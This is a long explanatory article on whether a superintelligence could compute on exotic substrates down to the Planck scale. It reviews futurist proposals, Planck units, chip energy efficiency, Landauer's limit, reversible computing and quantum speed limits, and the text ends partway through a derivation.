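# Could a superintelligence think at the Planck scale? Proposed exotic computers, their physical limits and what they mean for AI forecasts

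## What is being claimed, and the scales involved

Planck-scale computing is the conjecture that a sufficiently advanced mind could run on the smallest structure of space and time, in steps about 5 × 10^-44 seconds long. The Planck scale is the range of very short times and distances at which physicists expect both quantum theory and gravity to matter. No one has built or designed such a computer. The idea is one of several proposals for computing on exotic substrates, including nuclear matter and black holes. A substrate is the physical material on which a computation runs, such as silicon or neurons. These proposals appear mostly in futurist writing about superintelligence, an artificial mind far beyond human ability, but physicists have worked out some of the relevant limits in detail.

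The argument is that a mind, or at least everything it does, is a computation, and that the same computation can run on many substrates, much as one chess program runs on a phone or a mainframe. So a superintelligence need not stay on silicon, and it might move to another substrate if one is vastly finer and faster.

Philosophers call the middle step substrate independence. Nick Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2003) gives a standard statement of it, that mental states can arise on any of a broad class of physical substrates if the system has the right computational structure. Bostrom assumes this and grants that it is "not entirely uncontroversial". His version concerns conscious experience. A forecast of what a machine could do needs only the weaker claim that the same computation produces the same behaviour wherever it runs. This claim has mathematical support, since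 any general-purpose computer can imitate any other given enough memory and time.

"Enough memory and time" is a demanding condition, though. In *Energy requirements undermine substrate independence and mind-body functionalism*, the philosopher Paul Thagard objects that real information processing depends on energy, and that energy depends on the material. A given computation might still, in principle, run on something other than neurons. But the claim that minds are computations isn't enough to show that a mind could feasibly run on a particular substrate, and the proposals for exotic substrates rely on that inference.

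### Where the idea has appeared

On 27 June 1998, Anders Sandberg described what he called "sub-Planck computing" in *Re: AI singularity and turtles turtles turtles*, a message to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would remove most human limits. Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had been reading a paper by the physicist Manfred Requardt, who modelled space at the smallest scale as a network of nodes and bonds that change according to local rules. The hope was that the network would behave like ordinary space and time on large scales and at low energies. If so, Sandberg reasoned, known physics is a large-scale pattern on top of a cellular automaton (a set of cells that update by simple rules), and this bottom layer "looks like a great medium for doing computation" because it is truly discrete and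 has no noise.

He opened with a warning of "wild handwaving" and raised the main obstacles himself. Any tool for setting up a computation in the network might be far too large. The network's ordinary activity might also erode the computation, unless some Planck-scale barrier kept the two apart. He ended by suggesting that people concentrate on what to do in 2020. Two days earlier, in *Re: MEDIA: Forbes Magazine discusses AI and the Singularity* (1998), he had told the same list that going beyond nanotechnology would take a jump to nuclear densities, which "might be a real limit" because nuclear matter is very unstable under ordinary conditions.

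The list had already argued about limits in an October 1997 thread, *Re: Constraints on the "singularity"*. One member asked for the maximum computing power per unit volume, given "Planck space", the speed of light and the density at which matter collapses into a black hole. Another rejected all such limits in advance and proposed negative matter as a way round this one. Sandberg replied that with sufficiently advanced hypothetical technology and a lot of handwaving one can probably get round any law of nature, but that nobody can then say much about the result. That seems right, and it is a reason to judge the proposals by known physics even if their inventors object.

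Other writers reached similar conclusions by extending the trend towards smaller machines. According to Centauri Dreams' *SETI at the Particle Level* (2014), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued that components the size of an atomic nucleus would pack 10^18 times more densely than nanotechnology and exchange signals a million times faster, a combined gain of 10^24. He concluded that whole civilisations may already live in volumes "the size of nucleons or smaller". In *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), the futurist John Smart restated a hypothesis he had presented in 2010, that advanced intelligence everywhere moves into ever smaller and denser domains and ends in something like a black hole. Alex Vikoulov, in *Beyond Nanotech*, expects new substrates to succeed semiconductors "all the way down to the planckscale". The popular essay *When Physics Becomes Software* ranks civilisations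 by what they control and puts information processing at the Planck scale at Level 7, just after mastery of extra dimensions of space. Those dimensions are unrelated to "hyperdimensional computing", a technique that uses long vectors on ordinary chips.

*Quantum Substrate Minds* (2025), by the pseudonymous writer Iarmhar, is a recent and much longer treatment. It describes an artificial superintelligence that builds quantum co-processors, gives them its hardest reasoning, and then stores its plans and its model of itself in them, until its ordinary chips are only an interface. By then the mind is a pattern of entanglement, the quantum correlation between separate particles, spread across a region of space. Most of the essay concerns engineered matter: rings of qubits in orbit, refrigerated vaults and superconducting networks. Iarmhar asks whether spacetime curvature could be "the next substrate"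 only in a closing list of open questions. Iarmhar calls the whole scenario speculation, not prediction, and lists the breakthroughs it would need, including control over spacetime curvature and perhaps wormholes. Iarmhar also asserts that none of these violates known physical law, which is generous, particularly for wormholes. The essay gives no energy budget or error rate that readers could use to test its claims.

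### The Planck units

Three constants of nature go into the Planck units. The reduced Planck constant ħ sets the size of quantum effects, G sets the strength of gravity, and c is the speed of light. In metres, kilograms and seconds, ħ has units of kg·m²/s, G has m³/(kg·s²) and c has m/s. Multiply ħ by G and the kilograms cancel, which leaves m⁵/s³. Divide by c⁵ and the metres cancel too, which leaves s². The square root is a time, and no other product of powers of these three constants has the units of time. Similar combinations yield a length and a mass, and the mass times c² is an energy. With the constants in NIST's *Fundamental Physical Constants*, the official list from the US standards institute, the values are:

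| Unit | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Planck time | √(ħG/c⁵) | 5.39 × 10^-44 s |
| Planck length | √(ħG/c³) | 1.62 × 10^-35 m |
| Planck mass | √(ħc/G) | 2.18 × 10^-8 kg |
| Planck energy | √(ħc⁵/G) | 1.96 × 10^9 J |

Light covers one Planck length in one Planck time. The Planck mass is about 22 micrograms, the weight of a fine grain of sand, and the Planck energy is roughly two billion joules, the energy in a car's tank of fuel. These amounts become exotic when packed into a region one Planck length across.

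Planck proposed the system in 1899 as units that any civilisation could use (Caspar Jacobs, *Does Quantum Gravity Happen at the Planck Scale?*, 2025). General relativity and quantum field theory did not yet exist, so he can hardly have meant the units to mark where those theories fail. That interpretation came later, and one argument for it concerns clocks. To time an interval T, a clock needs an energy of at least about ħ/2T. It must also be smaller than the distance light travels in that interval, or its parts cannot act together. As T shrinks, more energy must fit into less space, and below about one Planck time the clock would become a black hole. *Will we ever quantize the centers of mass of heavy systems?* (2026) presents an argument of this kind and concludes that no real clock could measure an interval shorter than the Planck time.

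This is a limit on measurement, and nobody has settled whether time itself comes in discrete steps. *On the non-commutativity of geometric observables in different Lorentz frames* (2026) describes essentially all research programmes in quantum gravity as agreeing on a minimal observable length, presumably near the Planck length. The paper also sets out a well-known difficulty with this idea. In special relativity a moving observer sees lengths contract, so a length that is minimal for one observer should look shorter to another.

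Jacobs is more sceptical. He examines five arguments that current physics breaks down at the Planck scale and finds that none of them proves it. Combining physical constants to get a length is not proof, because the formula could also contain a very large or very small pure number, and because other constants give other lengths. Replacing G with the proton's mass, for example, gives about 2 × 10^-16 metres, some 10^19 times the Planck length. The black-hole argument implies a limit on what anyone can know about position, but does not show that the theories are inconsistent. Jacobs finds the strongest argument to be the one based on the infinities that appear when physicists extend quantum calculations of gravity to very short distances, but he holds that it too needs an extra assumption, that the same quantum constant ħ governs every field.

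Experiments are far from settling whether time has a fundamental tick at the Planck scale. *Physical implications of a fundamental period of time* (Wendel, Martínez and Bojowald, 2020) models time as a physical oscillator that interacts with everything that changes. In this model, a coarse underlying tick would make an atomic clock run slightly unevenly, and the tick's period is about 9.7 times the clock's period multiplied by its relative unevenness. The strontium clocks considered in the paper have a period of about 2 × 10^-15 seconds and keep time to about one part in 10^19. If the model is right, any fundamental tick must therefore be shorter than about 10^-33 seconds, a limit still ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the Planck time.

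The Planck time is roughly the timescale at which physicists expect their tested theories of gravity and quantum mechanics to stop being reliable when used together, but it has not been shown to be the shortest possible interval of time.

### From a neuron to the Planck time

| Event | Duration | In Planck times |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron firing at its top rate | about 10^-3 s | 2 × 10^40 |
| One clock cycle of a chip | about 10^-10 s | 2 × 10^33 |
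| One electron orbit in a hydrogen atom | 1.5 × 10^-16 s | 3 × 10^27 |
| Shortest interval measured directly, as of 2021 | 2.5 × 10^-19 s | 5 × 10^24 |
| Light crossing a proton | 5.6 × 10^-24 s | 10^20 |
| Planck time | 5.4 × 10^-44 s | 1 |

The neuron's figure comes from the forum post *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, which puts the brain's maximum frequency at around a kilohertz. The figures for the orbit and the proton are calculated from NIST's constants. The orbit is the one in Bohr's early model of the atom. The light that drives a strontium clock oscillates more slowly, about once every 2 × 10^-15 seconds, so 10^-15 seconds is a fair round figure for electrons in atoms generally. Light takes about 3 × 10^-24 seconds to cross the proton's radius and twice that to cross its width. The directly measured interval, from *Relational evolution with oscillating clocks*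 (2021), is the time a photon takes to cross a hydrogen molecule.

A chip's clock cycle is about 7 orders of magnitude shorter than a neuron's timescale, and the Planck time is about 33 orders of magnitude shorter still. A single clock cycle contains far more Planck times than the roughly 4 × 10^27 cycles that would fit into the age of the universe. The trend that Vikoulov extends to the Planck scale has covered a small part of this distance. In his 2000 paper *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd called that trend "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature".

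The table is easy to misread, because how fast a material's smallest parts move is a poor guide to how fast anyone can compute with it. Electrons in the atoms of a silicon chip move on a scale of 10^-16 seconds, but the chip's clock is about a million times slower because a useful switching event involves many electrons, some wire and a margin for error. Likewise, even if spacetime ticks once per Planck time, a computer made of spacetime might not be able to take one logical step per tick.

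### Throughput and serial speed

"Faster" can mean higher throughput or higher serial speed. Throughput is the total number of operations (elementary logical steps, such as flipping a bit) that a machine performs per second across all its parts. Serial speed is how quickly it completes steps that each need the result of the one before. Extra hardware raises throughput but does not speed up a strictly serial task. In a chess game, for example, move 30 has to wait for move 29, however many players are available.

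One processor can do the work of many if it runs fast enough. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* that whatever 10^20 processors can do in a time T, one processor can do in 10^20 times T. Many processors can replace a single faster one only when the task splits into independent pieces. Lloyd found a related tradeoff in the physics. A fixed supply of energy allows the same maximum number of operations per second however it is divided among logic gates, so if it is spread evenly over N gates, each runs N times slower than a single gate using all of it.

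One operation per Planck time is about 2 × 10^43 operations per second. Roughly 2 × 10^33 switches working in parallel would match that total, even if each ran no faster than those in a laptop. The claim that a mind could think in Planck-time steps is about serial speed, which is much harder to achieve. A single step that brief would take about three billion joules. De Garis's factor of 10^24 can be split similarly, into a factor of 10^18 from density and only 10^6 from speed.

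Whether serial speed or parallel processing matters more depends on the kind of thinking. A person recognises a face in well under a second, which leaves time for only a few hundred neural firings in a row, so the brain must do most of that work in parallel. Serial speed would help more with a long proof in which each line depends on the one before.

### Physics, engineering and minds

"Could a superintelligence do this?" runs together three questions with different kinds of answer.

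Researchers can calculate whether known physics allows a given machine. Aaronson says the calculation must count every resource the machine uses and apply all the known physics, rules he says some writers on exotic computers have casually ignored. If a proposal fails this test, that is strong evidence against it, but passing is only weak evidence in its favour. Lloyd cautions that there is "no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained".

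Whether anyone could build and control the machine is an engineering question, and so are both of Sandberg's worries about the sub-Planck network. Someone has to enter a problem, keep errors out and read the answer. Aaronson's experiment with soap film shows that a system can obey the laws of physics without reliably computing what the experimenter wants. According to folklore, soap film between two glass plates forms the shortest network connecting a set of pegs, a problem that is very hard for computers when there are many pegs. Aaronson tested this using copper rods as pegs. With three or four pegs, the film usually formed the shortest network. With more, it often settled into a longer one and sometimes failed to connect all the pegs.

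Whether a mind would run on the machine is a separate question. Substrate independence implies only that a mind would exist if the substrate carried out the right computation. The substrate would still need memory that lasts, parts that can communicate, and few enough errors to complete a very long chain of steps. It would also need some contact with the slower world outside. A mind that took one step per Planck time would take 2 × 10^33 steps while waiting for an ordinary chip to finish one clock cycle.

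## Silicon chips and the heat cost of erasing information

An exotic computer would have to beat ordinary computers, which are fast and still improving. The H100, a chip that NVIDIA sold widely for AI work in 2023, runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles a second. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that light travels only 16 centimetres in one such cycle. Processors in 2026 still run at a few billion cycles a second, but they do far more in each cycle. NVIDIA rates its 2026 chip, Rubin, at 1.75 × 10^16 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which would be almost ten million operations per cycle at the H100's clock rate. A 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips performs 7 × 10^20 of these operations a second, so each operation uses about 1.4 × 10^-13 joules of the energy the site draws.

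### Why clock rates stalled

A chip computes by charging and discharging tiny transistors and wires. Each round turns an energy of CV² into heat, where V is the supply voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge that a part holds per volt. The chip's power is therefore the clock rate times V² times the total capacitance that switches in each clock cycle. *RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026) uses this formula as the starting point for low-power design.

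For decades, engineers could shrink transistors and raise clock rates without increasing the heat per square millimetre. This is called Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. If every dimension of a transistor and its voltage are halved, its capacitance also halves, so CV² falls to an eighth. The smaller transistor can switch twice as often, and at that rate it uses a quarter of the old power. Four of them fit where one did before, so the chip gives off the same heat per square millimetre.

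It broke down in the mid-2000s because supply voltages could not keep falling. At room temperature, lowering the control voltage on a conventional transistor by 60 millivolts cuts the current by a factor of ten at best, so a transistor that runs on a very low voltage never fully turns off. According to Ho and colleagues, leakage grew from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with one-micrometre features to roughly 10% in chips with features a tenth that size. Supply voltages have levelled off at around 0.7 volts. At a fixed voltage, doubling the clock rate at least doubles the heat.

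Chip makers could still benefit from extra transistors by running them in parallel, and they designed their chips to do so. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, and AgentWiki gives 336 billion for Rubin. Designers also moved AI work to numbers with fewer bits, which need smaller circuits. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, which compounds to about 29-fold in a decade. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* reports a million-fold gain in throughput per megawatt over six generations of chips. This figure covers the output of whole AI systems, so it includes gains from memory, networking and number formats as well as from better transistors.

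### How fast a language model thinks

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which needs the output of the one before. It then adds the token to the text and starts again. Token 500 can depend on token 499, so the passes have to happen in order. The model can process the words of a question together, because they all exist already. Engineers can speed up the writing by having a small model predict several tokens ahead and the large one check them in a single pass, but the first wrong prediction and everything after it are discarded. An answer, including any reasoning the model writes out first, is therefore a serial chain, and tokens per second for a single user is a fair measure of serial speed.

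*Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, August 2026) reported that the OpenAI model generated up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras chips, 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which implies about 70 for Fable 5. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* reported that speed for a single session on a rack of NVIDIA chips in November, up from 596 a month earlier. In July, the fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* was Mercury 2, at 939 tokens a second. It refines many tokens at once, so it partly avoids having to generate them one after another. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra has a fast mode that is up to eight times faster than its standard mode, according to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026).

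A person speaks at about 150 words a minute, or a little over three tokens a second. If we measure thinking speed this way, Fable 5 is about 20 times faster than a person and the quickest models are about 250 times faster. This comparison is crude because people do much of their thinking without words, and a model may write thousands of tokens on something a person sees at a glance. I think the estimate could be off by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

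At 750 tokens a second, each token takes about 1.3 milliseconds, close to the shortest interval between two firings of one neuron. A chip running at the H100's clock speed completes more than two million cycles in that time. Much of the delay comes from moving data. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of main memory and can read 19.2 terabytes a second, so one full read takes 15 milliseconds. If a model filled that memory and needed all of it for every token, the chip could give a single user no more than 67 tokens a second, however fast its transistors switched. Designers avoid this limit by splitting a model across many chips or using only part of it for each token. They also let many users share each read, which raises total throughput but does not make any one answer faster. Better memory and wiring alone could therefore raise serial speed a good deal.

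### Landauer's limit

The minimum energy needed for computing does not depend on transistors. In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that every logical operation must release about kT of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, corrected him in 1961. Only operations that destroy information have to release heat. Ordinary arithmetic does this constantly. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example of 2 + 2 = 4, where the original numbers cannot be recovered from the answer because 1 + 3 also equals 4.

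The basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so a complete description of the present is enough to work out the past. Resetting a memory cell to 0, whether it held 0 or 1, reduces its possible states from two to one. The cell and its surroundings together must still have as many possible states as before, so the surroundings must now have twice as many. The lost bit survives there as a tiny difference in the motion of atoms that nobody can track.

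Entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of possible states, so doubling that number adds k ln 2. When surroundings at temperature T absorb heat, the heat equals T times the entropy they gain. Erasing one bit therefore releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One joule is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

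Erasing a bit takes less energy at a lower temperature, but refrigerating a computer on Earth doesn't lower the minimum total energy. The refrigerator has to pump the heat back up to room temperature, and even a perfect one uses enough work to raise the total to kT ln 2 at the outside temperature. The minimum is lower only where the surroundings themselves are cold, as in deep space.

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how many bits each operation erases. They reason that an 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it loses 8 bits. They add a little for intermediate steps and round to ten, which gives a ceiling of about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. They put the hardware of early 2025 at roughly 10^13 operations per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude lower. This gap is one part of their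 wider estimate of how far AI could grow.

Their starting figure was generous for 8-bit work. Rubin, a newer chip, reaches 7 × 10^12 operations per joule when the whole data centre's energy use is counted, which leaves a gap of about 6.6 orders of magnitude. With 4-bit numbers, the figure for the same site is 1.4 × 10^13.

The ceiling may also be too high. Even the 4-bit multiplier described by Ho and colleagues contains 16 AND gates and 12 small adders, all of which normally discard information. A circuit that erased only ten bits per 8-bit operation would need some reversible logic to clear most of its intermediate results without erasing them. A bit stored with only kT ln 2 of energy would also flip at random, so Ho and colleagues allow another one to two orders of magnitude for reliability.

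### The room left in present transistors

Ho and colleagues, who did their study at the research group Epoch AI, asked how far chips could improve without leaving the present technology. Their answer covers CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in almost every processor, used in the ordinary way, with the energy of each switch thrown away as heat. They split the energy of an operation into two parts:

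E = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × V²)

Ho and colleagues chose a range that future chips might reach for each quantity. Each switch would use between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, and each 4-bit operation would need between 30 and 3,000 switches. The figure of 30 comes from a stripped-down multiplier of about 300 transistors, of which a tenth change state in a given cycle. The figure of 3,000 allows for control circuits and other overhead. Each transistor would have 12.5 to 190 nanometres of wire, and the voltage would be between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. They left out leakage, which they calculated to be negligible in most cases for future transistors.

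They then drew many random combinations from these ranges. The typical result was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. The H100 does 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. To compare the two, they assumed that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits. Under that assumption, there is room for a 207-fold improvement over the H100.

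Rubin has used little of this room for improvement. AgentWiki lists the chip's power as 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, which, combined with NVIDIA's speed figures, leaves room for about a 150-fold improvement for 16-bit numbers and nearly 300-fold for 4-bit ones. The two figures differ because shorter numbers save less energy in real chips than the square rule predicts.

| Machine or limit | Number format | Operations per joule |
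|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| Rubin data centre | 8-bit | 7 × 10^12 |
| Rubin data centre | 4-bit | 1.4 × 10^13 |
| CMOS limit (Ho and colleagues) | 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 |
| Landauer's limit at ten erasures (Davidson and colleagues) | 8-bit | 3 × 10^19 |

If efficiency rose by 40% a year, a 200-fold improvement would take about 16 years, and closing the whole gap to Landauer's limit would take about 45. The estimate is uncertain because several of the ranges it uses are educated guesses about devices that nobody has made. Still, ordinary transistors probably cannot cover the last four orders of magnitude, from the CMOS limit to Landauer's limit, however they are designed.

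### Computing without erasing

Because Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, a computer that never erases can in principle go below it. Its gates must be reversible, which means the inputs can always be worked out from the outputs. An AND gate is not reversible because it returns 0 for three of its four possible input pairs. One reversible gate takes bits a and b, returns a unchanged, and replaces b with 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. Applying it twice restores the original pair.

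Landauer thought computing without erasure was impractical, because a machine that kept every intermediate result would soon run out of memory. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett showed how to avoid this problem. The computer runs the calculation forward, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backward, which returns its working memory to the starting state without erasing anything. According to Quanta Magazine, the basic method doubles the running time, though later methods can trade time against memory.

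Reversible logic saves little energy unless the circuit also moves its charge slowly. An ordinary chip connects an uncharged wire to the full supply voltage at once and loses ½CV². In adiabatic switching, the supply voltage instead rises slowly over a time t, and the charge can flow back to the supply afterwards. The loss is then (RC/t) × CV², where R is the resistance of the path, so making the rise ten times longer cuts the loss to a tenth.

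Thornton argues that reversibility saves energy long before chips get near Landauer's limit. If an adiabatic circuit erases a bit, it can't return the charge to the supply, so it loses all of the charge's energy as heat. By his figures, that heat is about a million times Landauer's limit of kT ln 2.

Reversible computing on such circuits saves energy by taking each step slowly. In the adiabatic range, energy per operation falls roughly in proportion to speed, but slowing the circuit too far raises it again because leakage adds up over the longer cycle. Ten chips at a tenth of the speed can match the throughput of one fast chip on roughly a tenth of the energy. This suits the arithmetic inside each layer of a language model, which splits easily into parallel pieces, but the model would produce tokens more slowly because each one depends on those before it. Thinking in Planck-time steps would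 require the opposite approach, making each step much faster.

Errors also bring back some of the heat. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, show that if each step goes wrong with a small probability ε, the machine gains about ε log(1/ε) bits of disorder per step. Error correction must either remove this disorder, releasing at least Landauer's minimum heat for each bit, or store it in an ever-growing memory. The heat or memory required therefore grows in proportion to the length of the computation. At one error per million steps, though, the disorder is only about 2 × 10^-5 bits per step, so the minimum heat is some 50,000 times lower than for a machine that erases one bit every step.

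Working hardware is at a much earlier stage. Engineers at MIT built reversible test chips in the 1990s, but interest faded while ordinary chips improved quickly. The most prominent current effort is Vaire Computing, a London start-up. Co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that its first chip used an older 22-nanometre process and combined simple adders and shift registers with a resonator, which recycles energy much as a pendulum does. In May 2025, Kahn (2025) reported that, according to the company, early tests of its components suggested they could halve electricity use for many computations. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports an August 2025 result for the test chip, named Ice River, which used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs another computing company, called it much closer to a useful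 reversible chip than anything before. Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University expected the technology to take a long time to spread, because it is slow and adding more chips to compensate raises the cost.

A 30% saving is worth about one year of ordinary progress. FirstPrinciples reports theoretical estimates of savings of up to 4,000-fold and a plan for a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. Vaire says it has a "deep belief that all computation will be reversible in 15 years", which looks very optimistic. Design tools are also improving. Thornton's RENESIS converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible adiabatic ones, a job that engineers have mostly done by hand. He expects such circuits to handle repetitive arithmetic but not to replace general-purpose processors.

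Superconducting circuits have come much closer to the limit. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites an 8-bit adder from 2019 that lost only 24 kT per junction. Circuits of this type usually run at about 4 kelvin, where 24 kT is less than the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature. But even an ideal refrigerator would use about 70 times that energy to remove the heat, and real ones use considerably more.

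### The cost over a full cycle

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, ask whether a machine that has to keep learning can still avoid the heat from erasing information. They begin with a case where this seems possible. A machine receives n blank memory bits and uses the reversible gate described above to copy n bits about the world into them. The copying erases nothing, so it can produce arbitrarily little heat if it goes slowly enough.

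This works only because the blank memory was supplied from outside. A cell that is certain to hold 0 is a resource, like a charged battery, and making one out of a used cell means erasing it. A machine with a finite memory must eventually reuse its cells. Takahashi and Hayashi include the heat released by erasure over a full cycle and find that the information a machine learns can't exceed the heat it releases divided by kT ln 2, which is again 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at room temperature. The same accounting applies to a quantum computer. Its gates are reversible, but it has to start from prepared qubits and must measure and reset them before reusing them.

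This result limits how much a machine can learn and retain per joule, but not how many reversible steps it can take while working on what it has learned. A machine could spend a trillion steps on a problem, each using almost no energy, and produce Landauer's minimum heat only for erasing the question, the answer and the errors. Reversible computing could therefore largely avoid Landauer's limit in long calculations on little data, but not in a mind that constantly takes in new information.

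No real system is anywhere near this bound. Takahashi and Hayashi compare two small language models, of 410 million and one billion parameters. The larger one took an estimated 4.4 × 10^9 more joules to train, and it could encode a test text of a billion tokens in 4.5 × 10^8 fewer bits. That is about 0.1 bits per joule, more than 21 orders of magnitude below the limit, although the figure depends on the length of text they chose. Bits per joule measures efficiency and is a poor guide to how intelligent a machine is. Djordjevic (2026) objects to this kind of measure in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, using a toy example in which one program learns the rule behind a task and another memorises every case, including an irrelevant detail. The second stores twice as much information but works in only about half as many new environments.

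### The comparison with the brain

Reilly and Lloyd draw a stronger conclusion from energy use. They write that training a large language model takes megawatts, while a brain of comparable performance runs on about 20 watts. They see this 10^5-fold gap as a sign of "fundamental architectural limitations in digital approaches", and conclude that the path to artificial general intelligence lies in new designs closer to biology rather than in scaling present ones.

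The comparison is between the power needed to train a model and the power needed to run a brain, but a brain takes decades to train. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 2 × 10^10 joules over 30 years. A 100-day training run uses 900 times as much energy at two megawatts and 45,000 times as much at 100 megawatts. A factor of 45,000 is still large, but the owner of a trained model can run as many copies as the hardware allows, whereas every human has to learn from the beginning.

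The difference is much smaller when only the hardware is compared. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. Dividing that by the energy the brain uses over 30 years gives 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, about seven times better than a Rubin data centre on 8-bit numbers. Estimates of the brain's computing power are uncertain by orders of magnitude, so the true ratio could be much higher or lower. But on these figures the brain is less efficient than Ho and colleagues' limit for ordinary transistors, so its efficiency is not evidence that chips need a new physical basis to match it.

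Most of the gap is probably in how much computation each system needs to learn. Davidson and colleagues assumed in early 2025 that a model of GPT-6's generation would train on about 10^29 operations, 100,000 times as many as a human. This difference is the best support for Reilly and Lloyd's view, since it suggests that much better learning methods exist. But those methods could run on the same chips, and they would make scaling more rewarding.

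Their appeal to physical tradeoffs is weaker. They cite the quantum bound on how fast a system with a given energy can change state, but at the 10^-16 joules they give for one transistor operation, that bound would allow switching tens of millions of times faster than real transistors, so it can't explain why chips use so much energy. They also estimate that the chemistry in one human body matches the combined speed of all the world's computers, which they put at one zettaflop (10^21 operations a second). This estimate counts every chemical bond that forms or breaks in any cell as an operation, even if it has nothing to do with thought. A single Rubin data centre already exceeds a zettaflop in 4-bit arithmetic.

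Wasted energy also doesn't by itself stop anyone from scaling. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 selling for $30,000 would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years, so power was a minor part of the cost of computing in 2023. Power matters more as data centres outgrow their local grids, but that is a problem of supply and expense, from which we can infer little about how capable the resulting systems can become.

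## One kilogram of matter computing at the quantum limit

Landauer's limit sets the minimum energy needed to erase information, but even a computer that erases nothing needs energy to run fast. In his 2000 paper, Lloyd used the link between energy and speed to calculate the maximum speed of a computer that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre. He called it the "ultimate laptop" and assumed that it put all its energy into computing, including the energy in its mass. His answer was about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, which is millions per Planck time, although each part of the machine would work far more slowly than that.

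### Bremermann's limit

The mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed the first limit of this kind in 1962. Einstein's formula E = mc² gives the total energy of a machine of mass m, and dividing that energy by Planck's constant h (6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, or 2π times ħ) gives a frequency, mc²/h. Bremermann conjectured that this is roughly the most bits the machine can process per second, about 1.4 × 10^47 for each gram.

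Bremermann concluded that hard problems need better methods, because raw speed will never get through all the possibilities. Even a computer with the mass of the Earth would process about 10^75 bits a second, which is tiny next to the roughly 10^120 possible move sequences in chess (Gorelik, 2009, *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*).

Bremermann's number was reasonable, but his argument for it was weak. Bekenstein and Schiffer (1990), in *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, describe two faults. He wanted a quantum limit but started from Claude Shannon's classical formula for how much information a noisy channel can carry. He then fixed the amount of noise by an obscure appeal to the energy-time uncertainty relation. That relation does not require an accurate measurement of energy to last a long time, though many people think it does, and Lloyd notes that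 critics accused Bremermann of misreading it. His limit also concerned sending bits, not how fast a machine can change its own state. Bekenstein and Schiffer still thought that later work had partly vindicated him, since sounder arguments lead to limits of the same form, a constant times the energy divided by ħ.

### How energy limits speed

In 1945, the physicists Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm correctly interpreted the uncertainty relation as a limit on how quickly a quantum system can change, as Deffner and Campbell (2017) explain in *Quantum speed limits*. A system's energy need not have one definite value, and if its spread is ΔE, the system needs a time of at least h/(4ΔE) to reach a state fully distinguishable from its starting state. But the spread can be huge even when the average energy is small, so this formula alone would allow a machine with very little energy to run at any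 speed. Margolus and Levitin (1998) ruled this out in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* by proving that the time is also at least h/(4E), where E is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have.

The new state is "fully distinguishable" from the old one if a measurement could tell them apart with certainty. A bit's 0 and 1 must differ this clearly for a computer to read them reliably.

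The proof needs only some trigonometry. A quantum state is a blend of components, each with a definite energy. The proof represents each component as an arrow whose length is its share of the blend, so the lengths add up to 1. An arrow with energy Eₙ makes Eₙ/h turns per second, so after a time t it has turned through an angle θ = 2πEₙt/h. The lowest possible energy counts as zero, so an arrow with that energy does not turn.

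At the start, all the arrows point the same way, and laid end to end they reach a distance of 1. The state becomes fully distinguishable from its starting point when the arrows cancel and the total is zero. The average of cos θ over the components must then be zero, and so must the average of sin θ. For any angle of zero or more,

cos θ ≥ 1 − (2/π)(θ + sin θ)

Averaging both sides at the moment of cancellation removes the sine and cosine and leaves 0 ≥ 1 − (2/π) × (average θ). The arrows must therefore have turned by at least π/2 on average, which is a quarter-turn. Since the average angle is 2πEt/h, it follows that

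t ≥ h/4E

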